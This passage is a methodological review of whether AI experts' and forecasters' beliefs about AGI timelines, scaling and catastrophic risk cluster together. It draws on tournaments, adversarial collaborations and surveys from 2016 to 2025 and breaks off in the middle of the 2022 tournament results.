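# How AI forecasters' beliefs cluster: evidence from tournaments, adversarial collaborations and expert surveys

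## What it means for beliefs to cluster, and how to measure it

People who forecast advanced AI disagree about when it will arrive, whether present methods will produce it, how dangerous it will be and how it will affect the economy. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Predictions of when AI will reach such a level are called timelines, and those for AGI range from a few years to most of a century.

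A belief cluster is a set of beliefs that the same people tend to hold together. If AI forecasts cluster, someone who expects AGI by 2030 probably also thinks that making today's models larger will be enough to get there (the scaling view), worries about catastrophe and expects very fast economic growth. If forecasts don't cluster, knowing their AGI date doesn't help much in predicting their other views. Clustering affects how much weight a set of forecasts deserves, because four answers that come from one general outlook are weaker evidence than four separate judgments.

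### Where the data come from

In a forecasting tournament, organisers put the same dated questions to many people and reward accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, and 89 were experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages over four months and had incentives both to be accurate and to write rationales that improved other people's forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the initial results. Because each participant answers many questions, a tournament can show whether the people who forecast early dates also forecast high risks. It also produces accuracy scores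 for questions that resolve soon, but nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades. Participants with a long list of questions will also give some of them little thought.

Adversarial collaborations come from science, where researchers with clashing theories jointly design a study to test their competing predictions. In forecasting, the two sides look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger question. The method is better at drawing out reasons than at changing minds. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects and found that they rarely abandoned their original theory, though many gained a more nuanced view of the problem. The sample may make the method look more effective than it is, since everyone who replied came from a project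 that had finished or nearly finished.

An adversarial collaboration cannot show how common its two camps are, because the organisers deliberately recruit people who disagree. FRI's 2023 collaboration, for instance, brought together eleven people with low estimates of AI risk and eleven with high ones. Picking people from the extremes also exaggerates correlations, though *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* explains that a true correlation of zero stays at zero on average. So if organisers selected people only on their risk estimates and the two camps also differed on timelines, the correlation between risk and timelines would probably be real, but exaggerated. This reasoning fails if organisers recruit through a social network, because people in one network may share opinions for many reasons. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration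 on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) reports that the high-risk group was recruited through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism community.

Expert surveys reach more people than tournaments or adversarial collaborations do, including people who wouldn't spend weeks arguing about AI. They are the best of the three methods for measuring how common a combination of views is, provided that the people who reply resemble those who don't. Often only a small fraction reply. Surveyors also tend to keep questionnaires short by giving different questions to different respondents. This doesn't distort the averages, but researchers can't correlate the answers to two questions if nobody answered both.

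### Bundles or separate questions

One view of the AI debate is that people hold one of a few general outlooks, and that their answers on timelines, scaling, danger and growth mostly follow from it. The opposing view is that these are separate questions, each with its own evidence, so a person's answer to one is a poor guide to their answers to the others.

If views cluster, answers should correlate even where no logic connects them, and the correlation should persist among people in the same profession. Mixed positions (AGI by 2030 with little to fear, or AGI in 2090 that is probably fatal) should be rare. If the questions are separable, mixed positions should appear about as often as expected by chance, after accounting for any logical connection between the answers.

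Field (2025) states the bundled picture most clearly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts who rated their agreement with nine statements. Field found that the answers fell into two groups. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system. Field called this the "controllable tool" view. The other view, "uncontrollable agent", holds that advanced AIs will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Whether respondents thought some AIs may have welfare that people should care about had little to do with their other answers.

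This evidence is at the right level because Field correlated the answers of individuals. However, the timeline question, "when should we build AGI?", measured what respondents wanted rather than what they expected. Those who held the tool view wanted AGI sooner, so a reader who mistook their answers for forecasts would conclude that people who expect AGI soon are less worried about it. The survey tentatively suggests the opposite. Safety researchers disagreed much more than academics with the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, averaging 1.86 against 3.18 on a five-point scale. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

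### Group averages and individuals

Studies of AI forecasts often report medians by group, such as experts and superforecasters. If one group gives earlier dates and higher risk estimates than another, that does not establish that individuals who give earlier dates also tend to give higher risk estimates.

That inference is the ecological fallacy, and *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* traces the warning against it to W. S. Robinson's 1950 work. Robinson compared literacy with foreign birth in the United States. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* recounts that states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy, although foreign-born individuals were less likely to be literate. Both can be true if immigrants settle in states where literacy is already high.

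A hypothetical example with ten forecasters shows how the problem arises with AI. Each forecaster gives the year by which they think AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, and the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100.

| Early group: year | Early group: risk | Late group: year | Late group: risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 22% | 2066 | 1.2% |
| 2033 | 19% | 2068 | 0.9% |
| 2035 | 18% | 2070 | 0.8% |
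| 2037 | 19% | 2072 | 0.9% |
| 2039 | 22% | 2074 | 1.2% |

The early group's average year is 2035 and its average risk is 20%, while the late group's averages are 2070 and 1%. Within each group, the correlation between year and risk is exactly zero. Across all ten forecasters, it is −0.98, close to the minimum of −1, so later dates go with lower risk.

If we rearrange the risks within each group so that they rise from top to bottom, and leave the years alone, the group averages stay the same. Within each group, people with *later* dates now give *higher* risks, with a correlation of +0.93, but the pooled correlation is still −0.97. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with stylised figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley, in which men had the higher acceptance rate overall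 (84% against 78%) although women had the higher rate in each of the two faculties.

Across all ten people, the date does predict the risk, but only because it indicates which group a person belongs to. That is a kind of cluster if the groups are natural camps, but if a researcher recruited five worriers and five doubters, the pooled correlation mostly reflects the recruiting.

This happens to a mild degree in Field's survey. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the study, and their answers differed widely from everyone else's. On whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, they averaged 1.29, against 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for industry staff. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. A rough calculation from these published figures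 suggests that the gap between safety researchers and the rest alone would produce a correlation of about 0.15 between the two answers. Field counted only correlations of 0.25 or more as links, so the gap probably accounts for a good part of this link, though not all of it.

The same caution applies to change over time. Kievit and colleagues give the example of coffee, which might make every drinker more neurotic even if heavy drinkers are less neurotic on average. Similarly, forecasters with early dates could give higher risks than their colleagues, yet each could lower their risk estimate when moving their date earlier, because the news that prompted the change also showed governments taking the problem seriously. Researchers can detect this only by questioning the same people repeatedly.

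### How much of the link is arithmetic

Some correlation between timelines and risk would exist even if nobody had a worldview at all. A forecast of catastrophe this century is roughly a product:

P(catastrophe by 2100) ≈ P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given powerful AI by then)

This estimate is rough because it leaves out catastrophes from weaker systems. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) splits the risk from superintelligent AI in the same way. If two people both put the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI at 10%, but one thinks powerful AI is 90% likely by 2100 and the other 30%, their overall risk estimates are 9% and 3%. This threefold difference comes entirely from their timelines.

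Differences in timelines can explain only part of the gap in risk estimates. In the table, everyone in the late group gives AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2074, and therefore by 2100. The groups' probabilities of arrival by 2100 can then differ by at most a factor of two, but their risk estimates differ by a factor of twenty. If AGI counts as powerful AI, at least a tenfold difference must come from their estimates of the danger given arrival.

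But that term also depends on when superintelligence arrives. An early arrival leaves less time for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. McAleese illustrated this with a 50% chance of existential catastrophe if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, falling by about one percentage point with each further year of research. At that rate, the risk would be 37% for arrival in 2035 and 2% for arrival in 2070. McAleese described the estimates as very uncertain, and they are guesses about a process that nobody has observed. Still, two people who accepted them and differed only on dates would end up about as far apart as the invented groups in the table.

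An early date also leaves more years before 2100 in which something can go wrong, though how much this matters depends on the kind of risk. McAleese distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable (asteroid strikes, for example), from step risks, which are concentrated around one event, and treats superintelligence as a step risk. On that view, most of the danger has passed soon after arrival, so extra years add little. Someone who instead sees AI as a constant risk of 0.2% a year would put the total risk by 2100 at about 12% for arrival in 2035 and 6% for arrival in 2070. But a long wait might build up a hardware overhang, which McAleese lists among the things that could raise AI risk. An overhang is a stock of computing power that new software could exploit all at once.

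Researchers can remove much of the arithmetic link between timelines and risk forecasts by asking for conditional forecasts, which assume that some other event happens. For example, "How likely is catastrophe by 2100, if powerful AI arrives in 2040?" has everyone assume the same arrival date. If people's own timelines still correlate with their answers, the remaining correlation needs another explanation, and a shared worldview is a serious candidate. Growth forecasts have the same difficulty, because a forecast of output in 2050 depends partly on how capable the forecaster expects AI to be by then. Economists have used variance decomposition, which divides the spread of forecasts among its sources, to separate disagreement about AI capabilities from other disagreement about growth.

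### Noise

Everything so far makes beliefs look more bundled than they are. Noise usually does the reverse. A person who gives 2045 today might have given 2055 next week, or under slightly different wording. Statisticians measure this with reliability: the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects lasting differences between them, where 1 means no noise and 0 means nothing else. Noise in either answer weakens the correlation between them, by a formula that *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

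observed r = true r × √(reliability of one answer × reliability of the other)

If timelines and risk estimates have a true correlation of 0.7 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.38 (0.7 times the square root of 0.6 × 0.5). The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one answer that the other accounts for, and it drops from about half to 15%. An observed correlation of 0.38 therefore does not establish that the beliefs are only loosely connected, because poor measurement could be hiding a strong connection.

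Running the formula backwards to recover the true correlation can be unreliable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though no correlation can exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two answers are unrelated. Someone who avoids extreme numbers will give moderate answers to every question, and this habit can create a correlation between answers even when the underlying beliefs are uncorrelated.

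### Resolvable disagreements and worldview disagreements

A real cluster of beliefs can still disappear once the facts are known. Conditional forecasts offer a way to test whether it would.

A disagreement is resolvable if we expect the answers to dated, observable questions to shrink it substantially. Halving the gap clearly counts as substantial, while shrinking it by a twentieth does not. Suppose two forecasters put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 1%, a gap of 19 points, and consider whether AI systems will do most AI research without human help by 2030. The first forecaster thinks this is 80% likely, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 24.5% if it happened and 2% if it didn't. The second thinks it is 5% likely, and would put the risk at 15% if it happened and about 0.3% if it didn't. Their disagreement is resolvable because in 2030 the gap will be 9.5 points if it has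 happened and less than 2 points if it hasn't.

Suppose instead that both forecasters give the event a 50% chance. Depending on the outcome, the worried forecaster would move to 22% or 18%, and the doubter to 1.1% or 0.9%. The gap would then be 20.9 or 17.1 percentage points, which averages to the same 19. The laws of probability imply that an event cannot be expected to bring two people closer if both give it the same chance and one's forecast stays above the other's whatever happens. A disagreement is a worldview disagreement when it persists like this across the best questions both sides can find and rests on general assumptions, such as how fast the world usually changes or how far to trust a long theoretical argument.

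Classifying a disagreement as "worldview" is more provisional than classifying it as "resolvable", because someone may later think of a better question. But the "resolvable" label depends on people changing their minds as they predicted. A doubter who promises to move from 1% to 15% may find reasons not to when the time comes.

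## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2025

Thousands of AI researchers have told surveyors when they expect human-level AI and how likely it is to end badly. Most published results are averages, which can't show whether the same people gave early dates and high risks. Two smaller surveys report how individuals' answers were correlated. In one, respondents who believed in scaling also tended to believe in progress toward AGI, but belief in scaling was not strongly linked to fear of catastrophe. In the other, several opinions about danger were correlated, but nobody asked respondents when they expected AGI.

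### The early surveys

AI Impacts, a research group based in Berkeley, surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences in 2016 and again in 2022. Both surveys asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is stricter than that of AGI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, notes that it is also stricter than the definitions in many earlier surveys. A stricter definition should produce later dates.

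In the 2016 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060. It was also 2060 in a separate team's 2019 survey of 296 researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). All three surveys took place before the release of ChatGPT, and their forecasts are now out of date.

The forecast dates barely moved in six years, but the risk estimates were less steady. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022, though the 2019 question was worded slightly differently. Answers in 2022 also varied widely. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave zero. Either two opposing camps or a continuous range of opinion could produce that spread. Finding a belief cluster would require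 checking whether the people who answered zero also gave later dates.

### Scaling and catastrophe in the NLP survey, 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey from the same summer, does report correlations between individuals' answers. It covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who work on getting computers to handle human language. The 327 respondents analysed, about 5% of those eligible, had each co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. They agreed or disagreed with 32 statements and guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each.

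Only 17% of respondents agreed with a strong version of the scaling view, which was that scaling up established techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents had expected 47% to agree, almost three times the actual share and the largest misjudgement in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of scaling did not reflect what most of the field thought. Even researchers can evidently misjudge how common a view is in their own profession if they rely on public debate.

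Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some of those who disagreed might have accepted a milder statement, since several respondents complained that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison.

More than half of the worried respondents must have rejected the scaling statement, because even if every scaling believer was also worried, they would account for only 17 of the 36 percentage points. A belief that scaling will work therefore cannot explain most of the worry about AI. These figures are approximate because they leave out people who called a question ill-posed or declined to take a side. The wording of the statements makes it easy to worry about AI while rejecting the scaling statement, since someone could expect a badly designed system to cause a disaster without thinking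 that it would be generally intelligent or that present methods would solve NLP.

Scaling believers could still worry more than everyone else, but the correlations limit how strong that tendency could be. Michael and colleagues used Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly people rank on two questions. They list the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the questionnaire, and the weakest of these is 0.28. The scaling and catastrophe statements come from different parts, and that pair is not on the list, so their correlation can't be much stronger than 0.28 in either direction.

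Opinions about what the technology could do were more closely correlated. People who thought a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language were more likely to think recent work was moving toward AGI (a correlation of 0.42) and scaling would be sufficient (0.30). They were less likely to think linguistic structure would be necessary (−0.38). Michael and colleagues describe "LM [language model] optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions, but warn that individuals don't divide cleanly between them. Even a correlation of 0.42 means one answer accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other.

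Responses to the survey's four statements about AGI and major risks all correlated positively with one another, so people who saw progress toward AGI were somewhat more likely to find an AI catastrophe plausible. But 23% of all respondents both found such a catastrophe plausible and thought NLP would have a good effect on the world in future.

Michael and colleagues then looked for larger patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of answers that accounts for the most variation between people, then the combination that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. The first component, which they named "Scaling Maximalism", explained 11.7% of the variation. The second, "Concern about Fast Progress", explained 5.5% and consisted mainly of the views that AGI is an important concern and that recent work is moving toward it. The catastrophe statement featured most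 prominently in a third component (5.2%), along with the opinions that most NLP research is dubious science and that much work on explaining models is on the wrong track.

So in 2022 some of the fear of catastrophe seems to have come from people with a low opinion of the field rather than people impressed by its progress. This is only suggestive, because the method makes its components uncorrelated by design, so separate components don't prove that the beliefs are independent. The percentages are also low partly because the analysis included dozens of demographic variables. Still, it took 34 components to account for 80% of the variation, which doesn't fit well with a division into two or three distinct groups.

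The sample has biases. More than a third of respondents found the survey through Twitter, and Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the membership of the field's main association. Michael and colleagues also suspect that some people answered to signal support for or opposition to an ideological camp. Such answers would make beliefs look more clustered than they are, so the true correlations may be even weaker than the modest ones reported. The survey had no question about arrival dates.

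### Dates and risks in the 2023 survey

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in October 2023, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They looked for the email address of everyone who had published at six leading venues the year before, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They asked about both HLMI and full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

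| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 5% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years closer, but respondents' risk estimates did not rise correspondingly. The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. On a separate question, the mean chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, went from 15.7% to 16.2%. If respondents had shared McAleese's illustrative assumption that each year of delay removes about one percentage point of risk, their estimates should have risen by about 13 points.

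That comparison uses two separate samples rather than tracking the same people, so it can't show whether individuals who forecast earlier dates worry more. The 2023 survey also recruited from more venues, although respondents from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else.

Comparisons between groups of respondents give mixed evidence on whether people who expect HLMI earlier also see more risk. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, against 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. But when asked how HLMI would turn out, the Asian-educated group gave an extremely bad outcome the same median chance as others did (5%) and an extremely good outcome a higher one (15% against 10%).

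Grace and colleagues also compared people by how much they had thought about smarter-than-human machines, but two of their tables contradict each other. In one, 71% of those who had thought about it a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. In the other, both groups have a median of 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. On the extinction question, the median was 9% for those who had thought about it a lot and 5% for those who had thought about it little. People who have thought more about the subject are probably somewhat more worried, but Grace and colleagues point out that worry may lead people to think about it.

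Optimism and fear overlapped here too. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Only 10% of respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, so most did not see themselves as part of a separate camp on timing.

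Grace and colleagues do not report the correlation between respondents' HLMI dates and their risk estimates. Anyone could calculate it from the anonymised responses, which AI Impacts released, according to the post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The published counts imply that at least 1,640 people gave both a usable HLMI date and an opinion on how HLMI would turn out. A sample of that size could distinguish a correlation as small as 0.05 from zero. Respondents were also told to assume, when answering the outcome question, that HLMI will exist at some point, which would remove part of the arithmetic link between timelines and risk.

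### Whether a stated timeline is a stable belief

The 2023 respondents put full automation 69 years later than HLMI. It should arrive no later than HLMI, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job. AI Impacts assigned the two questions to different people at random, so the gap can't be due to one group being more conservative. This makes it hard to sort people by their timelines.

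Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for HLMI and full automation differ. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first considered four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of obstacles. Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although the question asked only about feasibility. Others may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

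A smaller change, to the answer format, also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while the other half gave its probability within fixed numbers of years. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 with the second. AI Impacts had found a similar gap in 2022, 29 years with one format and 46 with the other. For a third method, researchers estimated how far their own area had come toward human-level performance while they had worked in it. Extending that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the October 2025 journal version of the paper.

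These differences make it risky to infer from one answer that someone has "short timelines". A researcher who says 2047 under one wording might well have said 2116 under another. Comparisons between surveys with different definitions are equally doubtful. Even a single survey's headline date depends on how analysts fit a probability curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps involve judgement calls.

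The average answer can shift with the wording even if individuals have stable views. Suppose a change of wording added exactly 69 years to everyone's answer. The people with the earliest dates would be the same under both wordings, and the correlation between dates and risks would be unchanged. If the wording instead moved some people's answers by 10 years and others' by 200, the order would change. The survey can't distinguish these cases because nobody answered both versions of the question. To find out, AI Impacts would have to ask the same people both versions, ideally some weeks apart.

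Anyone who correlates the public data should analyse each format separately. Respondents kept the same format throughout, so half of them gave systematically later dates for every milestone. Pooling the two halves would make dates for different milestones seem more closely related than they are. It would also make the link between dates and risk look weaker, because the format adds differences in dates that are unrelated to anyone's view of the danger.

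Risk estimates also depend on wording. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, even though a specific route to disaster can't be more likely than disaster by any route. Different people answered the two questions, and 5% and 10% are both popular round numbers, so a small difference between the groups could have moved the median from one to the other. Still, the result again suggests that many respondents don't have a precise figure in mind.

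### The objection to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. For some, respondents had to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts, and he thought that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully.

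Katja Grace, who leads the project, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She gave a longer defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and half the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk as the whole sample, 5%, so people already strongly worried about AI can't account for that figure.

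The reply gives a good answer to the suspicion that alarmed researchers were overrepresented in the survey. Dietterich's point about assuming HLMI is also weaker than it first appears, because the three questions specifically about extinction did not assume it, and their averages were higher (14% to 19%, compared with 9% for an extremely bad outcome given HLMI). The complaint about careless guessing is harder to answer. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough and probably unreliable, and defends them mainly as evidence against the claim that nobody in the field is worried.

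Both the guessing and the refusals could affect how strongly beliefs appear to cluster. Someone without a worked-out view may answer every question from a general feeling about AI, and that feeling alone could make the answers cluster. If people who doubt both that HLMI is coming and that AI is dangerous decline to take part, the survey could understate clustering, because it loses many of those who would most clearly show the two beliefs going together. Grace reports a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions, but thinks that figure unlikely.

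AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace said its results were coming soon. As of May 2026, the AI Impacts blog had no post announcing them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relied on the 2023 survey for the date by which researchers expect HLMI. That date probably doesn't reflect current opinion. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys them repeatedly, raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

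### Field's two clusters

Field designed this 2025 survey to explain why experts disagree about risk, so it is the most direct test of clustering among researchers. Field chose the nine statements by using a language model to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 interviews with AI experts, then rewording the most important ones. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists. On the survey's five-point scale, 5 means "strongly agree".

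| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The first two rows look like good evidence that these beliefs cluster. Safety researchers are the most confident in existing methods and take the risks most seriously, while academics and industry staff doubt both the methods and the risks.

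However, the safety group was tiny. Its published averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that it had seven members, mostly from one fellowship. With so few people, each average could easily be off by almost a point. The gaps in the first two rows are probably still too large to be due to chance, but they may reflect the views of that fellowship more than those of safety researchers in general. The whole sample is also smaller than the headline number of 111. Only 87 people got past the middle of the survey, and the published shares of academics, industry staff and others fit a total of 86.

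By a rough calculation, the gap between safety researchers and everyone else would by itself produce a correlation of only about −0.1 between faith in existing methods and the belief that risks are overstated. Field's network of the strongest correlations omits the statement about existing methods. This is weak evidence that the correlation is small, because the network also omits the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, which Field describes as highly correlated with other beliefs.

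Two respondents to Field's survey differed on whether the danger from AI depends on scaling current methods. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" and treated that doubt as a reason for calm. The other said that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about large language models, and thought the danger doesn't depend on present methods.

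The network contains five statements and the question about when people want AGI. Some of its links are almost true by definition. Anyone who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated will tend to disagree that researchers should be concerned about them, and anyone who thinks people can always switch off a misbehaving AI has an obvious reason to expect fewer catastrophes. The link with desired timelines is also unsurprising, because people who believe a technology is uncontrollable have a good reason not to want it. Those who wanted AGI soon mostly agreed that people can always turn AIs off (3.4 on average), while those who never wanted it built mostly disagreed (1.8).

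Even nearly opposite statements did not divide respondents completely. Field assigns the statement that risks are overstated to the "controllable tool" view, and 43% agreed with it. He assigns the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks to the "uncontrollable agent" view, and 77% agreed with it. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. They may have thought that the danger is real but exaggerated. The belief that advanced AIs will develop drives of their own is also central to the agent view, but safety researchers scored only slightly higher on it than everyone else (last row of the table).

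A network of correlations also can't show that respondents fall into two groups, because it would look the same if they were spread along a scale from "AI is a tool" to "AI is an agent", with most of them in the middle. Showing two groups would require a formal cluster analysis, or at least a chart in which answers pile up at both ends. Field's appendix has only plots of one answer against another, with fitted lines. Field has good evidence that several attitudes to AI risk vary together, but much less evidence that experts fall into two worldviews.

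Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals such as self-preservation, were less likely to think the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Learning about safety research may make people less sceptical, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it.

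An experiment within the survey could in principle have separated these explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and asked them to rate the statements again after reading it. Three were warnings, one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one by the technologist Bill Joy, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner that described a vivid near-future scenario. The comparison text was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the effect was not statistically significant, and the texts produced similar reactions.

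Field takes this resistance as support for the idea that people hold robust worldviews, but the experiment was too small for that conclusion. With about 22 people per text, a comparison of two texts would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which would be a surprisingly large effect for less than five minutes' reading. Even a much larger experiment with the same outcome would show only that short texts rarely change people's minds. It would not test whether seeing what AI systems actually do would change them.

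## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Field's respondents spent only a few minutes reading, but participants in FRI's 2022 tournament had months to change one another's minds, and FRI offered prizes for good arguments. Even so, at the end the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups disagreed much less about what AI would be able to do in the near future.

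### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to an FRI post written with Bridget Williams. Several other FRI summaries swap the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk, so there can't have been only 80. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 15 in long-run risks in general, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate.

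FRI recruited experts by contacting university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that community tend to take AI risk seriously, so the experts were probably more worried about it than their professions as a whole. Even so, the AI experts' median was below the 5% from AI Impacts' survey that year, though that survey's question assumed HLMI would exist and set no deadline.

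Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from every field working together. Next, FRI merged these teams so that each included both superforecasters and experts. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, producing more than five million words. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

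Every participant had to forecast the main existential risks. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as spending on the largest AI experiments, and could answer more of them. Anyone who forecast AI spending therefore also gave a risk estimate.

For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores.

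High scorers in both groups tended to give lower risk estimates. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. A simpler explanation for the low estimates among high-scoring experts is that people often assume others think as they do, so an expert who privately agreed with the superforecasters would have found them easier to predict. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the low estimates are right.

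### The gap that remained

FRI defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. It counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. The medians below come from 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI experts.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
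| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

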